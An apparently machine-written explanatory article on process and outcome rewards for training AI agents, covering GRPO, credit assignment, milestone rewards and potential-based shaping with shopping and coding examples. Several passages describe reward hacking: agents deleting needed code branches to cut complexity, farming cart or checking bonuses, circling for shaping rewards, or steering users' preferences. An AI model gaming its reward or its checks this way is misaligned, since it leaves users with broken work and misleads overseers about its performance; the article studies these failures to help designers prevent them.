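# Process rewards for AI agents: intermediate signals such as reaching checkout or reducing code complexity

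## Outcome rewards, process rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Since about 2024, developers have used it to train AI agents, which are language models that take a series of actions in an environment, such as a website or a code repository, to complete a task. The designer decides what earns the reward, and the simplest choice is to reward only the finished task. A process reward comes earlier, for instance when the agent reaches a checkout page or makes a function less complex.

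### Agents, episodes and returns

Suppose a shopper describes a product and asks an agent to buy it. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated store for this task, with about 1.18 million real products. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The *state* is the open page (search page, results, item or item details) and its contents. An *action* is a text search or a click on a button.

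A coding agent works in a repository. A developer asks it to fix a bug, or to simplify a complicated function without changing what it does. The state is the contents of the files, and the actions include opening a file, editing lines and running the tests.

The shopping agent sees only one page at a time and the coding agent sees only the files it has opened, so neither sees its whole state at once. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) therefore defines the state of a language-model agent as the history of everything it has observed and done so far. It defines an action as a whole message from the model, including its reasoning and its command, so each action consists of many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

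An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its policy. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from first action to last, and a *trajectory* is the record of an episode. In WebShop, an episode ends when the agent clicks "Buy".

The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

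return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps later counts as about 0.82. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's value, and at γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

### How a reward changes the policy

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the weights in the direction that raises the expected return. The oldest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the foundation of the methods that developers now use on language models. The agent attempts the task, and the algorithm compares the return with a baseline, which is roughly the current policy's average return. The algorithm then changes the weights slightly, making the attempt's actions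 more probable if the return was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. The difference between the return and the baseline is called the *advantage*, and it determines the size of the change.

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the dominant method, trains a second network to predict it, typically one as large as the policy. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek did away with the second network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task (64 per question, in their mathematics training) and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

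advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a shopping agent tries the sneaker task four times and buys the right pair once, so its rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.5 and each failure gets −0.5.

*VeriGate* (2026) points out that in the basic version, every action in an attempt carries the same advantage. Training therefore makes a pointless detour more likely if the attempt ended with the right sneakers, and an excellent search query less likely if the attempt failed. Working out which actions caused an episode's result is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as episodes get longer.

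*DeepSeekMath* also describes a step-by-step version of its algorithm. A trained model scores each step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. A good score at step 10 therefore raises the advantage of every token up to the end of that step, but doesn't affect later tokens.

### Outcome reward, partial credit and process reward

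An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result of an episode. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual form for agents, in which a program called a verifier runs after the episode and returns 1 if the agent has achieved the task and 0 if it hasn't. Where nobody can write such a program, a second language model may judge the final state, perhaps against a list of criteria.

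An outcome reward can give *partial credit*, a score between 0 and 1 for a result that is partly right. WebShop's reward counts how many of the requested attributes and options the purchased product has, adds one if the price is within the limit, and divides by the number of requirements. The sneaker instruction has four requirements: waterproof, soft sole, colour and price. A waterproof black-and-blue pair at 80 dollars with hard soles meets three of them and scores 0.75. A multiplier lowers the score if the product is the wrong type, since butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free" and come in packs of two. Partial credit can make an agent look more successful than it is. The best agent that Yao and colleagues trained averaged 62.4 points out of 100 but met every requirement in only 28.7% of tasks.

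A *process reward* is a reward given for a step or an intermediate state before the final result is known. Zhang, Geng and colleagues combine outcome and process rewards in a single function, which returns one value when the agent completes the task, another when a step makes progress, and zero otherwise.

Partial credit scores the end result, while a process reward scores intermediate steps. People easily confuse them because both can reward an agent that fails. Suppose a coding agent fixes a failing test at step 12 and breaks it again at step 30. The agent receives a process reward for the fix at step 12, but partial credit based on the share of tests that pass at the end gives it nothing for that test. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its outcome reward depends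 only on the final answer and is zero if there is no valid one. Its process reward adds up checks on intermediate products, such as a calculation or a version of some code, and the agent keeps it even if it never submits an answer.

The timing of a process reward is useful only if the training method uses it. If a designer adds up the process rewards in an episode and gives GRPO only the total, the timing is lost and every action again shares one score. The total can still separate a promising failure from a hopeless one, roughly as partial credit does.

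### Events, quantities and scores

Some process rewards attach to an event: the item is in the cart, the checkout page has opened, the target test passes. An intermediate event that a program can check in this way is a *milestone*. (WebShop has no cart or checkout page, so those two milestones need a fuller shop.)

Other process rewards are based on the change in a quantity, such as cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function. For ordinary code, this equals the number of decision points plus one, so a function with two simple "if" statements and one loop has a complexity of 4. If the agent removes one of the "if" statements, the complexity falls to 3 and the agent receives a reward of +1. If it adds a branch, it receives −1.

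Many useful steps trigger no event and change no obvious quantity. For example, when a shopping agent reads a product's details and decides against it, the cart stays empty. To reward such steps, designers use a *process reward model*, which is trained to score individual steps. The score's meaning depends on the model. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained theirs to predict whether the steps so far are correct. Choudhury's model predicts the agent's future return, which it learns from the average result of past attempts that took the same action in the same state. A correct step in an attempt that will probably fail scores high for correctness but low for expected return.

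### Proxies

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the actual goal, and a good proxy follows that goal closely. Whether a signal is a process reward depends on when it arrives and what it measures, so it can be a process reward by any definition and still be a poor proxy.

An agent can reach the checkout page just as easily with hard-soled sneakers in the cart as with the pair the shopper described, so a reward for reaching it doesn't show whether the product is right. In the coding example, if the function has a branch that handles an empty list, deleting that branch lowers the complexity by one and earns the reward, but the program then crashes on an empty list.

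Choosing milestones carefully reduces the problem but does not remove it. *MileGPO* (2026), a method for finding milestones automatically in WebShop and a household text game, is based on the observation that not every state on a successful path marks real progress. Xu and colleagues note that passing a check establishes only the property it tested. Scores given by a model fail in less visible ways. According to *TRIAGE* (2026), they may punish correct actions in failed attempts or reward narration that only sounds plausible. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, classes such scores as proxies unless they have been calibrated against what happens when the agent continues, or when it acts differently from the same point. During training, an agent may also learn to exploit the gap between proxy and goal, which is known as gaming or reward hacking.

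Outcome rewards are proxies too. WebShop's score relies on text matching, and a test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to test. The argument for outcome rewards is that they usually match what the designer wants more closely than intermediate signals do.

### Two reasons to reward steps

Designers reward steps for two reasons that have little to do with each other, and arguments about process rewards tend to run them together.

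One purpose of process rewards is to give more frequent feedback on the way to a result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) argues for this in terms of credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so marking a whole solution wrong gives little information, whereas labels on the steps show where the error is. Rewards for reaching checkout or lowering complexity usually serve this purpose. The designer cares about the purchase or the working, simpler code, and could drop the intermediate reward once the agent succeeds without it.

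The other is to approve the way the work is done. *Supervise process, not outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, 2022) argued for building AI systems this way and credited the idea mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Training on results alone may favour methods that score well but that no one would endorse. Uesato and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later shift in their preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not reinforce the steering. The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* records a newer name for the idea, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). Training counts only the immediate reward for each action, as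 if γ were 0, and the overseer considers the action's future effects when giving that reward.

A checkout reward is a small outcome reward in the middle of an episode, and it doesn't assess how the agent reached the page. With ordinary discounting, it credits every earlier action that led there, including accepting an unwanted subscription if that was the quickest way through. Evidence that milestones speed up learning therefore doesn't show that they make an agent's methods more acceptable.

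Approval also requires someone who understands the work well enough to judge each step. Uesato and colleagues note that engineers can optimise a chip layout for power consumption and area, while step-by-step feedback would require detailed expertise in chip design. Their rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

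### From mathematics to agents

Early work on step-level rewards for language models focused on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome-based and process-based training on a language task, using grade-school word problems. Without a reward model, training on final answers alone led to a similar share of wrong answers as training on full written solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but the quality of the reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, 12.4% of solutions had a faulty step in the best model that learned directly from final answers without worked solutions, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. One solution, for example, reached the correct answer of 12 face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". These reasoning error rates are rough because they come from only 200 problems per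 model. Each rate also has a range, depending on whether one human rater or both had to spot the error, and the ranges overlap.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, moved to harder competition-style problems and used far more labels, about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. When choosing among many sampled solutions, their process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. They did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their results show that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions, but not that step rewards produce a better policy. *DeepSeekMath* provided some evidence for the latter a year later, when the step-scored version of GRPO outperformed the outcome version in training a small model on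 mathematics.

According to Zhang, agents that act in an environment have been a major subject of this research since 2024, with episodes of 10 to more than 100 turns. Some methods developed for mathematics did not carry over to these agents. A step in a proof only adds text, so a program can try many continuations and compare them. An agent's action has uncertain effects on a website or a repository, and Choudhury notes that nobody can list the possible next states in advance. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes step rewards designed for agents' trajectories, whereas earlier work borrowed them unchanged from short problems in mathematics and code.

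An agent's intermediate progress can be easier to check than a line of reasoning. A few lines of code can check whether an item is in the cart or a test passes, whereas Uesato and colleagues had to pay human raters because they had no reliable program for checking intermediate reasoning.

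## Why a reward given only at the end teaches slowly

Training on an outcome reward alone can be slow for two reasons. The first is exploration. An agent seldom completes a long task by chance, so most attempts earn nothing. The second is credit assignment. When an attempt does earn a reward, the agent can't tell from a single number at the end which actions earned it. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has plenty of rewards to learn from but may still get poor guidance about individual steps.

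### Success is rare in long tasks

Suppose a task needs twenty steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.8, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. The chance of success is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. In GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same task, a group of eight attempts has about a 91% chance of containing no success. In that case, all eight rewards and their average are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

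*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls tasks where every attempt fails the "dead zone", because they give GRPO no learning signal. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hardest reasoning problems, even with 16 tries at each. The signal also disappears when every attempt succeeds, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes both cases for agents that call software tools.

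Now add a milestone after the fifth step. About 33% of attempts reach it, so about 96% of groups contain both attempts that reach it and attempts that don't, which is what GRPO needs. Later milestones are harder to reach:

| Rewarded event | Attempts that reach it | Groups of eight with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 33% | 96% |
| Step 10 | 11% | 60% |
| Step 15 | 3.5% | 25% |
| Step 20 (task complete) | 1.2% | 9% |

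A reward at step 5 can teach only the first five steps, but learning them lets the agent reach the later steps more often. If training raises the agent's reliability on each of those steps from 0.8 to 0.95, overall success rises from 1.2% to 2.7%, and the share of groups with a completed task rises from 9% to 20%. Partial progress is common. In the tests reported with MiRA, a milestone method for web agents, 42 to 49% of failures were agents stuck midway.

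A group of attempts can be useful with only one success. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the strength of the update scales with √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G attempts succeed. In a group of eight, this is 0 with no successes and reaches its maximum of 0.5 with four. A single success gives 0.33, about two-thirds of the maximum.

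These calculations assume that each step succeeds or fails independently, that the agent cannot repair a mistake, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Real agents violate all three assumptions. If mistakes cluster in the same attempts, the agent completes the task more often. In the extreme case, where an attempt gets every step right or every step wrong, the success rate is 80%. Recovery helps too. If the agent notices each mistake and can retry once with the same 0.8 chance, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 44% of the time.

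Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent completes a tenth of the tasks 11.5% of the time and never completes the others. Its average success rate is still 1.2%, but about 94% of groups now contain no success. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites evidence that the share of groups without a signal varies drastically between tasks.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tested for this effect in real training runs. Across checkpoints, the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated strongly with worse relative performance (r = −0.86). The evidence is weaker than that correlation suggests, because a model that is worse for any reason also fails every attempt on more problems.

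### One number for many actions

An agent makes four attempts to fix a bug in a date parser. In attempt A, it overwrites a configuration file by mistake, spends six steps restoring it and finally repairs the parser, and all the tests pass. In attempt B, it writes a correct repair at step 11, but at step 18 a careless search-and-replace breaks the file. Attempts C and D make no progress. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, as in the sneaker example, so every action in A gets an advantage of +1.5 and every action in B gets −0.5. The update makes A's overwriting of the configuration file more likely and B's correct repair less likely.

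Over many attempts, such errors tend to cancel out. Overwriting configuration files lowers the chance of success, so it appears more often in failures than in successes, and training eventually discourages it. But this can take many attempts. Suppose an action raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the agent needs about 800 attempts with the action and 800 without it. A check right after the action could need far fewer attempts if it measured the right thing.

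Longer episodes contain more actions to tell apart. According to Zhang, an episode typically takes 5 to 20 turns in WebShop and 20 to more than 100 in SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks. Zhang's survey estimates in one passage that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse at 100 turns than in a single-turn problem. A later passage, which is safer to rely on, rejects any universal multiplier because the noise also depends on the baseline, the mix of trajectories and how the actions vary together.

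Zhang also gives credit a precise meaning. Restore the situation just before an action, continue once with that action and once with a specified alternative, and repeat:

credit of an action = average final reward with the action − average final reward with the alternative

How much an action changes the expected reward depends on which alternative it is compared with and on how the agent continues afterwards. Measuring this also requires restoring everything that affects the result, which is difficult on a live website where stock levels or session data may have changed. A text log is not enough, because the same log can fit opposite effects. Zhang constructs two cases with identical logs in which an action raises the expected reward by 0.5 in one and lowers it by 0.5 in the other, because of a hidden variable that also determines the agent's action.

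PPO can give different actions different advantages, because its second network predicts the return at each step. But *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) shows, in an idealised analysis, that the signal from a final reward is multiplied by γλ for each step back from the end. Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how far PPO relies on the network's predictions. At γλ = 0.95, an action 50 steps before the end receives about 8% of the signal. Setting both values to 1 prevents this loss but makes the advantage estimates noisier.

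Some theory suggests that credit assignment is less of an obstacle than it seems. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study learning from a fixed collection of past attempts. They estimate a reward for each step, require the estimates to add up to the attempt's known total, and then train on them. If the collection adequately covers the situations and actions that the candidate policies would produce, outcome feedback is harder to learn from than step feedback by at most a factor that grows polynomially with episode length. They suggest that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

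An agent that must find those situations itself has no such guarantee. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that outcome feedback can support efficient exploration under certain conditions. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the reward function when feedback covers only the outcome, but roughly with the square of that number when feedback covers each step. In both papers the step rewards add up to the outcome, so neither result measures the benefit of rewarding an extra milestone such as reaching checkout.

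### How much work subgoal rewards save

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2022) proves that, in a simplified kind of task, adding equal extra rewards at subgoals saves computation compared with rewarding the goal alone. In these tasks, each action has a fixed result, and the agent can reach each subgoal on the way to the goal, such as picking up a key, only once per episode.

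The proof uses value iteration, a procedure that repeatedly updates an estimate V of how much reward the agent can still collect from each state:

new V(state) = the highest value, over all actions, of [reward + γ × old V(next state)]

Every state's estimated value starts at 0. With a reward only at the goal, the first round of updates gives a positive value to states one step away, the second to states two steps away, and so on. The starting state has no useful estimate until the number of rounds equals its distance from the goal. With subgoal rewards, positive values spread backwards from every subgoal at the same time. If every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, the number of rounds needed falls to the longest gap between consecutive subgoals, counting the start and the goal as subgoals. In one example grid, it falls from 8 to 3. For a twenty-step task with subgoals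 every five steps, it would fall from 20 to 5.

This saving is in computation, and the saving in attempts may differ. Each round updates every state from the known results of every action, so the agent has nothing to explore. Zhai and colleagues therefore also trained agents that learn from their own attempts, in small grid worlds. After 36 episodes in a maze, all 100 agents with intermediate rewards reached the goal, compared with 10 of 100 with the final reward alone. In a grid with locked doors, the figures after 120 episodes were 100 and 43. Three deep-learning algorithms, including PPO, also learned faster with intermediate rewards.

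When several routes lead to the goal, the agent may miss the shortest one because a longer route can offer more subgoals. In one grid, the shortest route took 12 steps, and each key or door earned 2 points. When the goal was worth 10 points, agents settled on a 24-step route that collected 12 points along the way. When the goal was worth 1,000 points, agents averaged 12.2 steps after 3,150 episodes. Both groups were reaching the goal every time by episode 350, so the success rate alone would not have shown the detour.

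The requirement that subgoals be one-way also matters. In a small Pacman game, agents with a reward for eating food won 98.4% of games after 2,500 training episodes. Adding a reward for surviving each move cut this to 12.9%, because the agents concentrated on dodging the ghost. A cart reward could cause similar trouble if the agent could collect it again each time it emptied and refilled the cart.

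A reward also works better when it comes soon after the step it is meant to reinforce. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, trained agents in a grid where some must block laser beams so that others can cross. Crossing a beam was necessary but originally earned nothing. Rewarding each agent's first crossing of each beam made learning much faster, but delaying that reward by up to four steps weakened the effect. The number of rewards was the same with every delay, so it does not explain the difference.

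### When an outcome reward is enough

The same calculation can also support using outcome rewards. If the agent gets each of the twenty steps right with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, it completes 36% of attempts, and 97% of groups of eight attempts provide a learning signal without any milestone rewards.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) compared training on a puzzle the model never solved with training on an easier version it sometimes solved. In the harder version, ten branches of ten nodes each extended from a centre, and a small language model had to find the path to a named endpoint. Outcome-only training did not help, and neither did three more elaborate methods, including two that score individual steps. On a version with three branches of three nodes, the model started with about 20% success and learned the task with all four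 methods. One of the step-scoring methods needed fewer training rounds than outcome-only training, although each round took more computation.

The step-scoring methods failed on the hard puzzle because they score a step by how much it changes the chance of final success. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero. Using stronger models for the continuations produced nonzero scores about 50 to 60% of the time, but the model being trained degenerated into repeating characters or words. A milestone that a program can check, such as a passing test, can be rewarded even without final success, though Prakash and Buvanesh did not test one.

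Adding an equal share of easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes each, let the model learn to solve the hard ones from outcome rewards alone. Other easy puzzles did not help. When they had two long branches, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, and when they had five short ones, it learned to look up the answer directly. Choosing easier tasks therefore takes some of the same care as choosing milestones.

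Designers can also start the agent closer to success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts attempts partway through a reference solution, which made a substantial fraction of its dead-zone problems learnable. Many developers first train the agent to imitate successful demonstrations. Designers can also have the agent make more attempts. In the twenty-step example, groups of 64 would contain at least one success about 52% of the time, but each task would take eight times as much compute. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) scores each attempt +1 for success and −1 for failure instead of comparing it with the group average. The agent then learns even from groups in which every attempt fails, but only to avoid what it tried.

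Shopping agents may already succeed often enough to learn from a reward given only at the end. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop with rewards for whole trajectories, and its score started high and improved quickly. On simpler puzzles such as Sokoban, a box-pushing game, agents improved at first, but then their performance collapsed. In one of these tasks their reasoning shrank to a few repeated templates, a failure the team calls the "echo trap". The puzzle agents used a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting success rate.

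An agent that already completes most of its tasks may improve little when it is rewarded only at the end. In ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, the agent in *SPA-RL* completed 73.1% of unseen tasks after imitating demonstrations. After further training with four standard outcome-only methods, it completed between 70.9% and 73.9%. The *SPA-RL* method, which learns to divide the final reward among the steps and adds a reward for actions that the environment can execute, reached 79.1%. Step rewards have also beaten outcome-only training in some software tasks, but they don't always do so. In the same ALFWorld comparison, Choudhury's step-value method reached only 73.9%.

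### What outcome-only training improves

Final success rates don't show what an agent has learned to do better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examined this. They trained models with outcome-only GRPO and then varied the number of turns allowed. The results for a 4-billion-parameter model, as the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, were:

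| Task | Full turn limit, before → after training | Quarter of the limit, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid (FrozenLake) | 61.6 → 72.4 | 30.3 → 28.7 |
| Writing code (DeepCoder-MT) | 48.3 → 59.0 | 34.0 → 29.2 |
| Calling tools (BFCL) | 26.4 → 30.2 | 3.0 → 2.5 |
| Querying databases (InterCode-SQL) | 33.5 → 46.0 | 23.1 → 23.1 |

Outcome rewards clearly helped when the agent had enough turns, but the gains vanished or reversed when it had few. To see why, Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained models in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of grid situations. Immediately after an inserted mistake, however, it did better in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of grid situations. After such a mistake, it also completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for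 the original model. The trained model's advantage appeared mainly late in an episode.

This fits the retry calculation, in which one chance to correct each mistake raised success from 1.2% to 44% without making any first try more reliable. Recovery takes extra turns, so a tight turn limit removes much of the benefit. Recovery also helps little when a mistake, such as paying the wrong seller, can't be undone. During training on the coding task, the average reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the measured quality of individual steps fell by 0.097.

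Accurate step rewards reduced the problem in the grid task, where a program can calculate the value of every action exactly. In the tool-calling task, where exact values aren't available, two methods with denser signals did about as well as outcome-only GRPO under tight turn limits. Zhu and colleagues had more success varying the turn limit during training without changing the reward. This improved results over ordinary training by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the full limit, and did not reduce average performance at the full limit.

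## Intermediate rewards that leave the goal unchanged

An intermediate reward can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

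Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with an agent moving along a short row of positions. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no limit on moves, it can collect more than the goal is worth without ever reaching it. If the designer also deducts 3 points for every move away from the goal, going forward and back costs 2 points, the same as with no bonus or deduction.

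### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, extended this repair to any task. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which reflects how near the goal the designer judges the state to be. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus an extra term:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

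Here γ is the return's discount factor. Adding this term is called *potential-based shaping*. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the set of optimal policies (those with the highest expected return) unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The proof is short. Take an episode of three actions, and write Φ₀ for the potential of the first state, Φ₁ for the next, and so on. The discounted sum of the extra terms is:

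(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving only the first and last. If the potential is zero in every terminal state (a state in which an episode ends), only −Φ₀ remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

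Klassen also gives the argument state by state. Shaping lowers the expected return of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. This holds whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

### Cart and checkout as potentials

Suppose a shop has a search page, product pages, a cart and a checkout page, and the agent earns 1 for buying the right sneakers and 0 for anything else. The designer sets γ = 1 and assigns potentials of 0 to search, 0.25 to a product page, 0.5 to the cart, 0.75 to checkout and 0 to every terminal state. The agent's rewards, including the final one, are then:

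| Step | Right purchase | Wrong purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Search → product page | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Product page → cart | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Cart → checkout | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Checkout → purchase | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

The agent earns a reward for each step towards a purchase, but loses all of these rewards if it makes a wrong purchase. Both totals equal the outcome reward alone, because the search page has a potential of 0.

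If the agent puts the sneakers in the cart and takes them out again, it gains 0.25 and then loses 0.25, so the total is 0 however many times it does this. With a plain bonus of 0.25 for each item added to the cart, ten repetitions would earn 2.5, more than the reward for the right purchase.

Setting the final potential to 0 is as important as rewarding changes in potential along the way. Suppose the agent can abandon the task by closing the session, and the program calculates the final potential from the last page viewed. Closing the session at checkout would then earn 0.75, because nothing cancels the three earlier rewards. An agent that is 60% sure it has the right sneakers would expect 0.6 from buying them and 0.75 from giving up. If the final potential is 0, giving up earns 0 in total, so buying is the better choice.

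At γ = 1, any other constant would also work, as long as all terminal states share it. When γ is below 1, a nonzero constant is discounted more the later the episode ends, so it can reward the agent for finishing early or late. Setting the constant to zero for every terminal state avoids this.

### Rewards that do not have this form

Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary when the designer assumes nothing about the task. For any added reward that is not a difference of potentials, someone can construct a task in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by proving that potential-based shaping is the only safe addition even when it has to be safe across a much smaller set of possible transitions between states.

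A bonus of another form can still be harmless in a particular shop. If every purchase passes through the cart, a bonus of 0.25 for the first item added raises the total reward for the right purchase from 1 to 1.25 and for the wrong one from 0 to 0.25, so the right purchase is still best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But a designer has to know how the task works to tell which other bonuses are safe, and a general-purpose agent may encounter shops its designer has never seen.

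Designers often depart from the safe form by adding bonuses for actions. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) studies a controller that decides what a language model should do next, such as retrieve information, draft an answer, check it or submit it. In its one-step task, submitting earns 1 and checking earns 0, so a bonus greater than 1 for checking makes checking the best action, even though it fails the task. Few designers would choose a bonus larger than the task's whole reward, but if the agent could check repeatedly, a bonus of 0.1 would have the same effect after eleven checks.

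Yi and Song prove a version of the shaping theorem for episodes of limited length, but in their experiments they set all potentials to zero and rewarded only the final result. The controller still learned to check more often. On tasks adapted from a retail customer-service benchmark, the share of attempts with a check before submission rose from 0 to 17.2%, and the average score rose from 33.7% to 51.9%. On research questions, however, premature submissions increased by 25 percentage points.

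### Potentials as first guesses

The theorem leaves open how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, answered part of that question for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. After every action, the algorithm corrects one entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × [reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate]

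The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. Given the same experiences, both make identical corrections, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) enters the bracket either way. The first learner receives it as part of the reward. For the second, γΦ(s′) comes from the estimate for the next state and −Φ(s) from the old estimate.

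The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates, so under those rules both learners also behave identically. A potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess of each state's value.

A wrong guess takes time to correct. Suppose the designer gives a gift-guide page a potential of 0.75, although every link on it ends the session with no reward. The agent starts by valuing each link at 0.75. With α = 0.1, it has to try a link 11 times before its estimate for that link falls below 0.25. Guesses that are too low can be worse, because the agent may avoid the states it needs to visit. Wiewiora cites results showing that such an agent may take time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once. If the guesses are too high and each action has a fixed result, the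 time is only polynomial.

The best guess is the true value of each state under an optimal policy. With that potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Designers rarely know the true values, but they can approximate them from milestones. In one of the experiments that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in a grid and then reach a goal. The potential was:

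Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) ÷ 5

Here n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal without collecting the flags. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8.

Language models trained with policy gradients have no table of estimates, but the telescoping sum still applies. From any state s onward, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s). If the algorithm weights each action by the return from that action onward, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from that weight, so the potential acts as a baseline. It can reduce noise in the updates without changing their average. Shaping can do more in PPO when the algorithm relies on its second network's predictions, because the potential can supply information that network has not yet learned.

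In basic GRPO, exact shaping has no effect. The algorithm uses only each attempt's total reward, and all attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same amount, −Φ₀, to every total. Subtracting the group average then removes it. If every attempt fails, the totals are still equal and the agent still learns nothing. The milestone at step 5 in the earlier twenty-step example gave 96% of groups a signal only because failed attempts kept the reward. A designer who gives GRPO only totals therefore has to choose between that signal and the guarantee that the goal stays unchanged.

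### Discount factors and step limits

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, for agents, the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the return and the terminal potential must be zero. It also allows potentials that depend on the whole history before an action, which suits language-model agents because their state is their history.

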